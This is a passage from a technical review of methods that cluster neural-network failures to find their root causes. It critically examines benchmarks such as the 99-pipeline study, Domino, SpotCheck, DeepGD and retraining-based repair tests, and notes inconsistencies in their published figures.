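| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 93% / 65% | 77% / 34% |

An 18% threshold for rare causes is high, since few engineers would call a cause rare if it produced one failure in six. The recommended pipeline covered more than 90% of the causes that made up between 5% and 20% of a set, but no pipeline did well on causes below 5%. DBSCAN may leave the few images from such a cause as noise or attach them to the edge of another group, and K-means tends to spread them over the larger clusters.

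The 5% limit may not carry over to larger test sets. In one set for the steering network, only 2 of 290 images were rescaled, too few for any method to do much with. A condition that caused 4% of the 5,371 gaze failures would supply more than 200 examples. DBSCAN might find such a group easily, because it relies on the number of neighbouring images rather than their share of the set. Attaoui and colleagues varied the share and the number of images together, so it is hard to tell which matters.

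For a safety analysis, the drop in coverage is more worrying than the drop in purity, because an engineer can notice a mixed cluster and examine it more closely, but nothing in the output indicates that a cause is missing.

### Failures that the networks already had

The team also ran the pipelines on the original failures of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. These failures had no known causes to compare with, so the team again used unsafe values of simulator settings instead, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes. The recommended pipeline scored 87% purity and 100% coverage. A pipeline with HUDD's heatmaps, UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity, 92%, with 91% coverage.

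These scores are based on a looser coverage rule than those for planted causes. A cluster counted as covering whichever scenario had the most images in it, even if that scenario made up far less than 90% of the cluster. The 100% is therefore easier to reach than the 96.7% for planted causes.

High purity was also easy to achieve for one of the three networks. Of its 283 drowsiness failures, 279 belong to a single scenario, an unrealistic picture in which the eyelid mostly hides the pupil, so even random clusters would average about 99% purity. If the recommended pipeline also reached 99% on that network, its overall average of 87% means it averaged only about 81% on the other two.

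Nearly all the scenarios for the gaze network are boundaries between neighbouring classes, and the researchers again did not compare them with groups formed from the labels alone. They base their main conclusions on the planted causes.

### Two sets of scores for the heatmap pipelines

The study contains conflicting figures for heatmaps. A table that compares planted with existing failures gives the pipeline with HUDD's heatmaps, UMAP and DBSCAN a purity of 99% and a coverage of 96% on planted causes, averaged over the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. The appendix lists the scores network by network:

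| Network | Purity in the appendix | Coverage in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 69.6% | 100% |
| Drowsiness | 58.7% | 50% |
| Head pose | 68.3% | 75% |
| Average of the three | 65.5% | 75% |

Rounding can't explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points in purity. The pipeline with pixel heatmaps has the same problem, with 99% in the main table and an average of about 66% in the appendix. The main text and appendix also differ on a pipeline without heatmaps, VGG-16 with UMAP and K-means. The appendix implies that its clusters covered 24 of the 29 scenarios, while the main text gives 20. A version that Attaoui and colleagues dated March 2024 still has the 99% figure.

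The lower heatmap scores are more likely to be right. They agree with another statement in the main text, that no pipeline based on heatmaps or autoencoders had an average purity above about 70%. The researchers' explanation, that heatmaps can't capture causes affecting every pixel, also makes sense only if the scores were low. Still, anyone citing this study as evidence that appearance works better than heatmaps should first recompute the scores from the published clusters. On existing failures, the heatmap pipeline had the higher purity.

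### How far planted alterations resemble real causes

Noise, blur, darkness and scaling account for 24 of the 29 planted scenarios, and all four are easy to see. The team blurred images with a radius of 30 pixels and cut the brightness to 30% of its original value. Simple measurements, such as average brightness, sharpness and the presence of a black border, might separate these images without a neural network. The study has no such baseline, so it is hard to know how much of the 94.3% reflects the quality of the pipeline.

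These alterations also favour features from ImageNet. A general-purpose network represents many image properties, including ones unrelated to gaze or head pose. Fine-tuning removed some of that generality, and purity fell sharply. Fine-tuning might instead raise purity for a subtler cause, such as an eyelid covering slightly more of the pupil than usual, because only features adapted to the task would register it.

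Attaoui and colleagues consider the risk that they designed the data to suit their method. They reply that none of the algorithms uses prior knowledge of the data, and that anyone can repeat the experiment with other causes because the data are public. This addresses the concern that they tuned the algorithms to the alterations, but the choice of alterations could still favour some algorithms. Their stronger argument is that the alterations imitate real problems, including poor lighting, camera shake and defective cameras, and that other researchers have used several of them to test networks. The pipeline also covered all eight head-pose scenarios, four of which change only part of the face.

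Another limitation is that the team ignored every cluster with no planted images, assuming that these ordinary failures had some older cause. They had little choice, since they didn't know those causes. But an engineer would have to inspect more than the 174 clusters, and the purity score doesn't measure whether the ignored clusters mixed several problems.

A planted alteration is also a failure scenario, not a fault in the network. Planting a fault would require changing the network or its training. Noise and blur might cause failures for the same reason, such as a training set with only clean pictures. A pipeline that put those failures in one cluster would have found the fault but would get a lower purity score. A mask might also make the head-pose network fail for two unrelated reasons, and a pipeline that separated those failures would appear to produce redundant clusters.

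### Slice discovery and Domino

Researchers in a neighbouring field, slice discovery, do plant causes in the training data. A slice is a group of inputs that share some property, such as chest X-rays without a drain. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding slices that are as coherent as possible and in which

average error in the slice > average error overall + ε

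where ε is a chosen margin. Failure clustering starts from the failures alone, whereas slice discovery searches correct and incorrect answers together. That provides the successes needed for comparison. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe a classifier that is right about 90% of pictures of zebras with people but would seem, from a cluster of its errors, to fail on all of them.

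Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of cause:

- For a rare slice, they made a subclass scarce, so that it formed between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they linked the right answer to something irrelevant. A network that learns to detect birds by looking for sky will report birds in empty skies.
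- For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

Some cases used a real network trained on these data and were kept only if the network did worse on the planted slice. Others used simulated predictions with the remaining errors scattered at random, so the planted slice was probably the only one to find.

Their own method, also called Domino, uses CLIP or a similar network to extract features from each image. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping bell-shaped groups. The model uses the true and predicted labels as well as the features, so each group tends to contain one type of error. To score a result, the team took the ten inputs that fit a discovered slice best and counted how many belonged to the planted one.

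Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This is far below the coverage in the 99-pipeline study, but the tests differed. Domino had to search through correct answers as well as failures, and its planted causes were often less visible than a black border. For example, a test image doesn't show that its type of object is scarce or that images in the training set were mislabeled.

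The experiments also compared representations, using the same mixture model each time. For real networks trained on photographs, CLIP did no better than a network trained on images alone. Both beat the tested classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points, but the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a network relying on an irrelevant cue probably represents that cue in its activations. A network trained on very few examples of a subclass is less likely to represent what distinguishes it. Activations may therefore be good for finding cues a network wrongly uses but poor for finding distinctions it never learned, which fits the contrast between background brightness and blur in heatmaps.

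For correlation slices in photographs, sorting the inputs by true and predicted label alone beat Domino's mixture model. This makes sense because a network that mistakes sky for birds makes one particular kind of error. A more sophisticated clustering method should therefore beat this baseline before anyone credits it with finding causes.

### SpotCheck: a complete list of blind spots

A method that misses a planted slice may still have found a real weakness that nobody planted. To rule this out, Plumb and colleagues created SpotCheck, a benchmark in which they know every blind spot. They call a coherent group of images a blind spot if a classifier does much worse on it. SpotCheck's images are simple drawings of shapes and text, and the classifier has to report whether there is a square. The researchers mislabeled all training images in a chosen category, such as those with a striped orange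 square and text on a speckled background. The trained network was about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and nearly always wrong inside them.

Their scoring is stricter than Domino's, which is based on only ten inputs. A discovered group matches a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that blind spot. The method has found the blind spot if the matching groups together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. A method can therefore split a blind spot into several groups without penalty. A separate false discovery rate measures the share of groups that match no blind spot. Each method could return up to ten groups.

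| Method | Representation | Found, drawings | False discoveries, drawings | Found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's activations, reduced to two dimensions | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | Classifier's activations | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | Activations of a specially hardened network | 43% | 3% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, the team's own method, adds the classifier's confidence to the two reduced numbers and fits a mixture model like Domino's. The photographs come from a large public collection, and the planted blind spots are categories such as zebras, or elephants with people. All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though the team lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%. The team couldn't calculate false discoveries for the photographs, because a network trained on real photographs has blind spots besides the planted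 ones.

On drawings, the two methods that use the classifier's own activations did best, the reverse of the result in Domino's experiments. On photographs, Domino overtook Spotlight. Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP, whose training pictures resemble photographs more than coloured shapes. No representation seems to be best for every kind of image, so the success of VGG-16 on simulated faces may not extend to other tasks.

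Recovery worsened on both drawings and photographs as the number of blind spots per network rose from one to three. Most earlier benchmarks had planted only one. Much of the error came from methods merging two blind spots into one group, a failure of premise B. More narrowly defined blind spots, which are also rarer, were harder to find for all four methods on photographs and for all except Spotlight on drawings. Two versions of Spotlight with different settings had nearly the same average score but differed in which blind spots they found, and an engineer without a list of true blind spots has no obvious way to choose between them.

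Planting a cause in the training data is less reliable than altering a test image. With photographs, the network learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 attempts, and it failed more often when they were narrow. Plumb and colleagues dropped the failed attempts, which left a larger share of broad blind spots, which are easier to find. They also say that nobody knows whether blind spots created by wrong labels behave like natural ones.

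### When the right grouping is not unique

SpotCheck had to solve a problem that affects any test with planted causes, which is that different lists of causes can describe exactly the same failures. Suppose a network fails whenever a picture is dark or shows a mask, and that pictures that are only dark, only masked, or both are equally common. One researcher might list the blind spots as "dark" and "masked but not dark", while another might list them as "masked" and "dark but not masked".

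Under SpotCheck's rules, the second list scores zero against the first, because neither blind spot counts as found. The group "dark but not masked" lies entirely within "dark" but contains only half of it. Only half the pictures in "masked" belong to "masked but not dark".

Plumb and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring any two blind spots to have different values for at least two of the same features, and Attaoui and colleagues do so by altering each image in only one way. In real failures, a picture can be dark, blurred and masked at once, and several ways of dividing the failures may then be equally accurate. Tests with planted causes therefore measure performance on cases where one division is clearly right.

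### Recent benchmarks

Newer methods report better scores, but the tests remain limited. *LADDER* (2024) uses a language model to work out what the members of a slice have in common. On medical images, it reports a 50% improvement over Domino and another method, measured by the same count of the best ten inputs. *CB-SLICE* reports consistent improvements over earlier methods in recovering well-known biases. Before clustering the errors, it changes the network's concept scores one at a time and keeps the concepts that shift the prediction most, which ties the groups more closely to what drove the output.

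A test based on well-known biases measures whether a method finds the problem researchers already had in mind, but not how many others it missed. *HiBug2* notes that the field has no standard evaluation process and that error slices have no ground truth. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) examines, with human participants, the separate question of whether people can use the slices.

A search that tries enough combinations of properties will also find some with high error rates by chance, so any combination it finds needs to be confirmed on a fresh set of inputs. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), on auditing language models, includes results from SliceLine, a tool that looks for combinations with high error rates. In one controlled test, questions with two particular properties had an error rate of 88%, and those that also had a third property had an error rate of 95%. The paper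 treats such combinations as candidates and warns that a long combination is not separate evidence that each property in it explains the errors.

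## The number of clusters as a count of faults

The pipeline that Attaoui and colleagues recommend made about six clusters for each cause they had planted. This is a minor nuisance for an engineer who inspects each cluster, but it matters more to researchers who treat the number of clusters as the number of faults when they compare test sets and testing methods. These researchers rely on premise C, that cluster boundaries fall where causes change.

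Testers want to count faults because labels are expensive. A person must label each new image before anyone can tell whether the network got it right, and a tester may be able to afford only a few hundred labels. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeepGD* that labelling failures with the same cause wastes the labelling budget.

### How the estimate works

In their 2021 study of test diversity, Aghababaeyan and colleagues collect every image the network gets wrong in the training and test sets. They cluster these failures by VGG-16 features and labels, using UMAP and HDBSCAN, then drop the noise points and count each remaining cluster as one fault. A test set detects a fault if it includes at least one failure from that fault's cluster.

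The result depends on several settings, including how many neighbours UMAP links to each failure, how tightly it can pack them, and the minimum number of failures in an HDBSCAN cluster. The team tried more than 500 combinations for each network and chose among them using two scores and plots of the clusters' feature values.

One score is the silhouette index, which SAFE also uses and which compares each failure's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. The other is density-based clustering validation, or DBCV, which starts by giving each cluster the value

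V = (separation − sparseness) / max(separation, sparseness)

Sparseness is roughly the longest step in the shortest set of links that joins all the cluster's members, and separation is the smallest gap to another cluster. DBCV lengthens distances in thinly populated regions before measuring either. The overall score is the average of the clusters' V values, weighted by cluster size, with noise points counting as zero. Both DBCV and the silhouette index run from −1 to 1. A long, thin cluster lowers the silhouette index but can score well on DBCV if it has no gaps, so DBCV suits HDBSCAN.

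| Images and network | Failures clustered | Silhouette | DBCV | Test failures dropped as noise | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 58 of 1,215 | 85 |
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 72 of 1,542 | 137 |
| Clothing, LeNet-4 | 6,793 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 101 of 1,157 | 141 |
| Small photographs, 12-layer network | 2,880 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 56 of 1,707 | 187 |
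| Small photographs, ResNet20 | 3,575 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 78 of 1,384 | 177 |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 3,160 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 213 of 3,009 | 147 |

The first network has about 109 failures per cluster and the fourth about 15, perhaps because networks fail on digits in fewer ways than on photographs. That would not explain the difference between the two digit networks, which are closely related. LeNet-1 has 22% more failures than LeNet-5 but 61% more clusters. LeNet-1 might have more faults, or the scores might have favoured a finer clustering setting for it.

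### What the count was for

Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted to know which properties of a test set indicate that it will reveal many faults. They drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each property with the number of clusters the set covered.

The best-performing property was geometric diversity, det(V·Vᵀ), where each row of V holds the VGG-16 features of one image. This is the squared volume of the box-like shape that the rows span. It is large when the images differ in many directions and zero when two are identical. Geometric diversity correlated significantly and positively with the number of clusters in all 30 combinations of network and size. The standard deviation of the same features, a simpler measure of spread, did so in 10 of them.

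The team also tested seven coverage metrics, which measure how thoroughly a test set exercises the network's neurons. Only 18 of 210 correlations were positive and significant. They concluded that testers should choose diverse images rather than rely on coverage to find faults.

The correlations for diversity were modest, mostly around 0.3. With 60 test sets, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant only about two-thirds of the time, so 30 significant results out of 30 is surprisingly consistent.

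In preliminary experiments, the team had found no significant correlation between the same kinds of metric and the plain misprediction rate. They suspected that redundant failures were hiding the relationship, which is part of why they turned to clusters. But a random set of 100 images contains little redundancy to remove. The 12-layer network gets about 17 in 100 photographs wrong, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues report in the DeepGD study that a random set of 100 covers about 14 clusters. At that size, the number of mispredictions and the number of clusters are nearly the same, so it isn't obvious why only the number of clusters should correlate with diversity.

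### From estimate to yardstick

Later studies use the count to rank methods for choosing test inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues turn it into a fault detection rate for a test set S:

FDR(S) = |F_S| / min(|S|, |F|)

Here |F_S| is the number of clusters that the set covers, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and |F| is the total number of clusters. If a set of three images includes two failures from the same cluster, and there are four clusters in all, the rate is 1/3.

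DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm to find a set of images that scores well on both geometric diversity and uncertainty. It measures uncertainty with the Gini score, 1 − Σp², where the p's are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. The score is highest when the probabilities are all equal.

With 100 images, DeepGD's detection rate was between 39% and 59% on the six networks from the earlier study, compared with 10% to 14% for random selection. Its average lead over the second-best method that doesn't look inside the network was only 2 percentage points, or about two clusters.

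*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) uses the rate to decide whether a test set is good enough to rely on. It predicts the rate before anyone labels the test images, using a relationship learned from the training set. The best predictor was the mutation score, which is based on slightly altered copies of the network. A test set detects a copy if it contains an image that the original network classifies correctly and the copy misclassifies. Across all networks tested, the predicted rates accounted for at least 94% of the variance in the actual rates.

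Distance-based surprise coverage also predicted the rate well, accounting for at least 90%. This metric measures how widely a test set's inputs range in their distance from the training data. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had found no significant correlation between it and the number of clusters in any of their 30 combinations. Test-set size may explain the difference. They compared sets of equal size, whereas in a collection of mixed sizes the larger sets would tend to have both more coverage and more clusters.

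TEASMA requires a more accurate count than DeepGD does. DeepGD uses the count to compare methods, and the best method still comes first if every total is too high by the same factor. With TEASMA, a tester might trust a network's accuracy because the test set covers 90% of the clusters. That trust depends on the list of clusters being complete, but the list omits every fault that produced too few failures to form a cluster.

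*CAFD* applies the original software and settings to three more networks. It reports 319 faults for a network that classifies the small photographs, 690 for a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 5,801 for ImageNet. The count of 319 is well above the 177 and 187 in the earlier study, which used the same images but different networks. The new network could have more faults, or settings chosen for other networks could be splitting its failures into too many clusters.

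*CAFD*'s results also show why detection rates are comparable only between sets of equal size. On the small photographs, its rate falls from 75% with 100 images to 57% with 300, even though the number of clusters covered rises from 75 to 171.

The method in *CAFD* outperforms five rivals on a measure of distinct faults, at every test-set size and on all three datasets. It trains a simple model to predict whether the network will fail on an image, not to find failures that differ from one another. Its success suggests that, for small test sets, the measure mostly counts failures. ImageNet, for example, has 5,801 clusters, so two failures in a set of 500 images will seldom share one.

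### Where mispredictions and clusters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both measures for 15 selection methods in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. Their 30 settings cover handwritten digits, steering angles, Android apps and film reviews, and most include a shift in the data, such as corrupted or adversarial inputs. For the images, they cluster using ResNet-50 features, UMAP and DBSCAN. For the apps and reviews, they replace ResNet-50 with networks suited to those data.

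On average, distance-based surprise adequacy is the best method for classification by both measures. It picks inputs whose internal activations are unusual compared with the training data, and it finds 105 mispredictions and 10.2 clusters, against 59 and 6.9 for selection by Gini score. But it is in the top statistical group in 21 of 22 classification settings by mispredictions, and in only 12 by clusters. Some of the reversals are large. Each entry below gives mispredictions first, then clusters.

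| Setting | Surprise | Gini score | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 59.8 / 11.8 | 51.3 / 8.3 | 1.0 / 0 |
| Digits, half of them adversarial | 125 / 6.8 | 118.3 / 16.5 | 61.3 / 11.3 |
| Film reviews, linear model | 123 / 2.0 | 68.5 / 2.0 | 21.3 / 4.0 |
| Film reviews, 500 to 1,000 selected | 610.2 / 2.7 | 356.2 / 2.3 | 109.3 / 2.8 |

The first three rows are averages over test sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, so the highest possible value is 125. On the adversarial digits, every input that the surprise method chose was a misprediction, yet random selection covered more clusters with half as many mispredictions. Counting faults is meant to reveal this kind of redundancy. The redundancy may be real, since adversarial images made in the same way could exploit the same weakness.

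The film-review results are harder to interpret. The classifier labels a review positive or negative, so it can make only two kinds of mistake. If the two clusters that contain the 123 mispredictions are those two kinds, the count shows little about how many causes the surprise method found. Zhang and colleagues recommend that method for classifiers in general, but on all four models tested with ordinary reviews, it covered fewer clusters than random selection.

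Some of the published cluster counts must be wrong. In one Android setting, a method averages 13.25 clusters from 0.25 mispredictions, which is impossible because a test set needs at least one misprediction for each cluster it covers. Two film-review settings list identical cluster counts for all 15 methods, although the mispredictions differ, and one steering setting has a negative count. None of these settings is in the table above, but they affect the overall averages.

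The steering results also depend on how large an error counts as a failure, since a steering network is almost never exactly right. Zhang and colleagues average over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. The number of faults therefore depends on a definition of failure chosen before clustering begins.

### Two settings, two rankings

Both scores measure the shape of the clusters, and a compact group can form for reasons unrelated to any defect. When Zhang and colleagues clustered the same misclassified Android apps with UMAP and with PCA, the silhouette index was 0.83 with UMAP and 0.06 with PCA. UMAP pulls neighbours together, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the scores to choose settings, including how tightly it does this. If they calculated the scores on UMAP's output, as is usual, tighter packing could have raised the scores without making the clusters match the root causes any better.

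A small invented example shows what this can do to a comparison. Suppose a network has 18 failures, at these positions along a ruler:

- Tightly packed: 0, 1, 2, then 6, 7, 8, then 12, 13, 14 cm.
- Loosely packed: 30, 34, 38, then 54, 58, 62, then 78, 82, 86 cm.

Test set P includes the failures at 1, 7 and 13 cm, and test set Q includes those at 14, 34 and 58 cm. An engineer links failures that lie within some cut-off distance of each other, and treats any group of fewer than three failures as noise.

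| Cut-off | Clusters | Noise points | Silhouette | Faults found by P | Faults found by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 3 | 9 | 0.76 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 cm | 4 | 0 | 0.76 | 1 | 3 |

The short cut-off separates the three tight groups and discards the loose ones. The long cut-off recovers the loose groups but merges the tight ones. P therefore looks three times as good as Q with one cut-off and a third as good with the other, although each contains three failures.

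The silhouette index, calculated without the noise points, is the same for both cut-offs. DBCV, without its adjustment for thinly populated regions, is 0.38 for the short cut-off and 0.75 for the long one, because it penalizes the short cut-off for its nine noise points. An engineer who followed the scores would therefore choose the long cut-off, 4 cm. That would be right if the nine tightly packed failures had one cause but wrong if they had three, and the engineer can't tell which from the distances alone.

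### The failures left out

In the 2021 study, clustering discarded between 3% and 9% of the test failures from each of the six networks as noise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore undercount the faults, but they consider this acceptable because testers care most about faults that cause frequent failures.

A small share of the failures can come from a large share of the faults. For the house-number network, the team dropped 213 test failures and counted 147 clusters. If each dropped failure had its own cause, the total would be 360, and this network would move from third place to first. That is an extreme assumption, but even a few real causes among the noise points would matter in a safety analysis. Dropping these failures also affects comparisons between methods, because a method that is good at finding isolated failures gets no credit for them.

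### Shared features

The most specific objection to the diversity result is that the diversity measure and the clusters both use VGG-16 features. If a test set's images are spread widely in those features, its failures will tend to be spread widely too and so fall into more clusters. Diversity could then correlate with the number of clusters even if the clusters were unrelated to root causes. The objection is stronger for DeepGD, which uses these features to search for diverse test sets and is then evaluated with clusters built from them.

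Aghababaeyan and colleagues anticipated part of this. For two of their networks, they clustered the whole test set, including inputs the networks handled correctly, and checked whether random test sets that covered more of these general clusters also covered more fault clusters. The eight correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none was both positive and significant. They concluded that shared structure in the data does not explain the link between diversity and faults.

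With 60 test sets, any one of these correlations could be off by about 0.25, but their average is close to zero, which is fairly good evidence against a link as strong as the one between diversity and faults. The result for standard deviation also supports the researchers' case. Standard deviation uses the same features as geometric diversity but correlated with the fault count only a third as often, so sharing features does not guarantee a correlation.

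The check is indirect, however, because it replaces diversity with the number of general clusters covered, which may not measure the same thing. If the test set fell into about ten large clusters, one for each class, almost any 100 images would cover them all, so the number covered would hardly vary and there would be little to correlate with. A more direct test would keep the diversity metric and build the fault clusters from different features.

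Zhang and colleagues come close to this by using ResNet-50 features for the clusters. In their seven settings that used digits, sets chosen for geometric diversity covered an average of 2.9 clusters, and random sets covered 3.0. This comparison is inconclusive because most of these networks were so accurate that either kind of selection found few failures. But even in the adversarial setting, where the network got half the images wrong, diverse sets covered only slightly more clusters than random sets (11.8 against 11.3). Retraining provides better support for DeepGD, since networks retrained on its selections improved more than those retrained on selections from competing methods.

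## Repair as a test: retraining on one cluster at a time

In ordinary software, engineers can fix a bug and see which crashes stop. The closest equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it on some of its failures and see which others disappear. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a test of this kind to defend counting each cluster as one fault. The test bears on premise D, that engineers can remove each cause without removing the others, and on premise B, because failures that share a cause should disappear after the same repair.

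### How the repair test works

For each cluster, the test has four steps:

1. Choose 85% of the cluster's failures at random and add them, with their correct labels, to the original training data.
2. Retrain the network on the combined data.
3. Measure its accuracy on the remaining 15% of the cluster.
4. Measure its accuracy on each of the other clusters, and average the results.

The network originally got all these inputs wrong, so its accuracy on every cluster starts at 0%. If the failures in a cluster share a fault, retraining on most of them with the right labels should correct many of the rest, giving high accuracy in step 3. Accuracy in step 4 should be low if the other clusters have different faults. The original data stay in the training set so that the network still handles the inputs it previously got right.

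Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran the test on two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They used the ten largest clusters for each network and repeated each retraining with five random selections. The 12-layer network averaged 66.64% on the rest of the retrained cluster and 27.74% on the other clusters. The ten published results for the retrained clusters average 64.64%, so the 66.64% may be a misprint. For the other network, ResNet20, the averages were 69% and 29.80%. The researchers concluded that failures in the same cluster tend to share a fault and that failures in different clusters tend to have distinct ones.

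Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *GIST*, repeated the test with a different pipeline. Their tool tests one network with inputs generated for another, and they wanted to know how many types of fault the reused inputs would reveal. They took features from the tested network instead of a separate one, and clustered three kinds of artificial input: photographs with slightly altered pixels, pictures made by a generative network, and film reviews with altered wording. For each kind, they retrained two networks on each of their five largest clusters, with three random splits per cluster.

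Zhang and colleagues applied the test to three randomly chosen clusters from each of their four kinds of data. They describe retraining on 85% of a cluster but don't say whether they also included the original data.

| Study | Inputs and network | Clusters tested | Accuracy on the rest of the retrained cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Photographs, 12-layer network | 10 | 65% | 28% |
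| | Photographs, ResNet20 | 10 | 69% | 30% |
| Tambon and colleagues | Altered photographs, DenseNet | 5 | 86% | 9% |
| | Altered photographs, VGG19 | 5 | 66% | 10% |
| | Generated pictures, PreResNet | 5 | 51% | 7% |
| | Generated pictures, VGG16 | 5 | 57% | 9% |
| | Film reviews, RoBERTa | 5 | 95% | 33% |
| | Film reviews, DistilBERT | 5 | 91% | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 3 | 67% | 21% |
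| | Steering angles | 3 | 87% | 19% |
| | Android apps | 3 | 81% | 32% |
| | Film reviews | 3 | 79% | 16% |

The retrained cluster improved more than the others in all 62 trials. The result holds across several kinds of data and ways of building clusters. But if no cluster ever fails the test, the test may be too easy.

### One cause cut in two

A cluster could pass this test without representing a separate fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network classifies which way a driver's head is turned, and its only flaw is that it was trained on too few dark pictures. It fails on 200 dark pictures, 100 with the head turned left and 100 with it turned right. A pipeline puts the two directions in separate clusters.

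An engineer retrains the network on the original data plus 85 of the 100 dark pictures of heads turned left. It now correctly classifies 12 of the remaining 15, or 80%. It also correctly classifies 45 of the 100 dark pictures of heads turned right, because it has learned something about darkness in general. Retraining on the other cluster instead gives the same numbers with the clusters swapped. The two clusters share one fault, and retraining on a mixed batch of dark pictures would have repaired both, but the test indicates two faults because the cluster used for retraining improves far more each time.

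The engineer could further divide the left-turned heads into slight and sharp turns. Retraining on some of the sharp turns might correct 85% of the remaining sharp turns, 60% of the slight ones and 40% of the heads turned right. The test would then indicate three faults, and a finer division could indicate more.

This happens because a network usually improves most on inputs that resemble its new training examples. Clustering algorithms group similar inputs, so retraining on part of a cluster should improve the network more on the rest of that cluster than on other inputs, whether or not the clusters have different causes. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence for premise C.

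For the photograph experiments, Tambon and colleagues generated inputs for many networks by slightly altering the same starting photographs, then clustered the results together. One cluster could therefore contain several near-copies of the same photograph, with some in the 85% used for retraining and others in the 15% used for testing. Such overlap would make the repair look more successful than it was. The researchers point out that shared originals could also make retraining on one cluster affect another.

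### Two causes that one repair removes

The opposite mistake, taking two faults for one, is also possible. Suppose the head-pose network's training set has few dark pictures and, separately, someone mislabelled many of its pictures of drivers wearing sunglasses. The network normally relies on the eyes. Retraining on dark pictures, in which the eyes are hard to see, teaches it to use the outline of the head instead, which also helps with sunglasses. If accuracy rose to 80% on the remaining dark pictures and 75% on the pictures with sunglasses (again, invented numbers), the test would suggest a single fault.

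That would be wrong under the definition of a fault as a human error, because people made two errors. The answer is less obvious under the definition by removal. Adding dark pictures, the repair the engineer tried, removes both groups of failures, so it can't separate the causes. Correcting the sunglasses labels might remove only one group, which would separate them.

The repair test covers only one kind of repair, adding correctly labelled failures to the training data. Engineers can also correct old labels, add an output class or change the architecture. Two of the gaze clusters that Fahmy and colleagues illustrate, closed eyes and eyes looking at the middle centre, need new output classes. The test doesn't include that repair, so its result for such a cluster would not show whether the missing class was the cause.

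### The effect of labels

A cluster can pass this test even if its errors have only their true and predicted labels in common. Because Aghababaeyan and colleagues cluster partly by label, many of their clusters probably contain a single kind of mistake, such as cats that the network classifies as dogs. Training on more of these cats may correct the cause of these errors, or it may simply make the network more likely to output "cat" when an animal could be either. Since all the held-out images in this cluster are cats, that shift would improve accuracy on them, but not on a cluster of trucks mistaken for cars.

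The effect could be stronger when there are only two possible answers. If a network wrongly calls a review negative, any push towards "positive" may correct the error, whatever its cause. Tambon and colleagues suggest that this is why retraining on one cluster of reviews helped the others so much. It might also explain why accuracy on the other clusters ranged from 8% to 50%, depending on which of its five clusters RoBERTa, a language network, was retrained on. A push towards "positive" would help only the clusters of positive reviews, so the gain would depend on how many clusters shared the retrained cluster's mistake.

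### Controls that could separate these explanations

One useful control is a random group with the same size and the same labels as the cluster. For a cluster of 60 cats that the network calls dogs, an engineer would draw 60 images at random from all the cats that it calls dogs, retrain on 51 of them, and test on the other 9. If random groups do as well as the cluster, the labels and the amount of new data are enough to explain its success. If the cluster does clearly better, its members share something beyond the type of mistake.

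This control would not rule out the possibility raised in the thought experiment, because dark pictures of heads turned left have more in common than a random selection of failures. To test for that, the engineer could split a single cluster by a property that nobody suspects of causing the error. For example, the engineer could divide the 60 cats by whether they face left or right, then run the repair test on the two halves. Any gap between the halves would show how much resemblance alone can produce. Two real clusters would have to show a larger gap before it counted as evidence of separate faults. Splitting the cluster at random as well would show how much the results vary by chance.

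None of the three accounts of the repair test reports either control. They also don't report retraining on the original data alone, which would show how many failures disappear without training on the cluster.

The published comparison also uses different test images for its two figures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compare each large cluster with the average of all the other clusters, most of which are smaller. If large clusters are easier to repair, they could score higher for that reason. A fairer comparison would keep the test images the same. For example, it could compare accuracy on held-out cats after retraining on other cats with accuracy on the same held-out cats after retraining on trucks. The researchers tested each retrained network on every other cluster, so they would have had the numbers for such a comparison among the ten largest clusters, but they published only averages.

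### Why the other clusters improve

Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain the improvement on other clusters as a side effect, since repairing one fault may partly repair related ones. That is plausible, but a fault related to many others might be expected to have a wider effect than an isolated one, and the improvement was almost the same whichever cluster they used. For the 12-layer network, accuracy on the other clusters stayed between 27.06% and 28.60% across all ten retrainings. Averaging over nearly 200 clusters would hide some of the variation, but such steady results also suggest that much of the improvement came from something common to every retraining.

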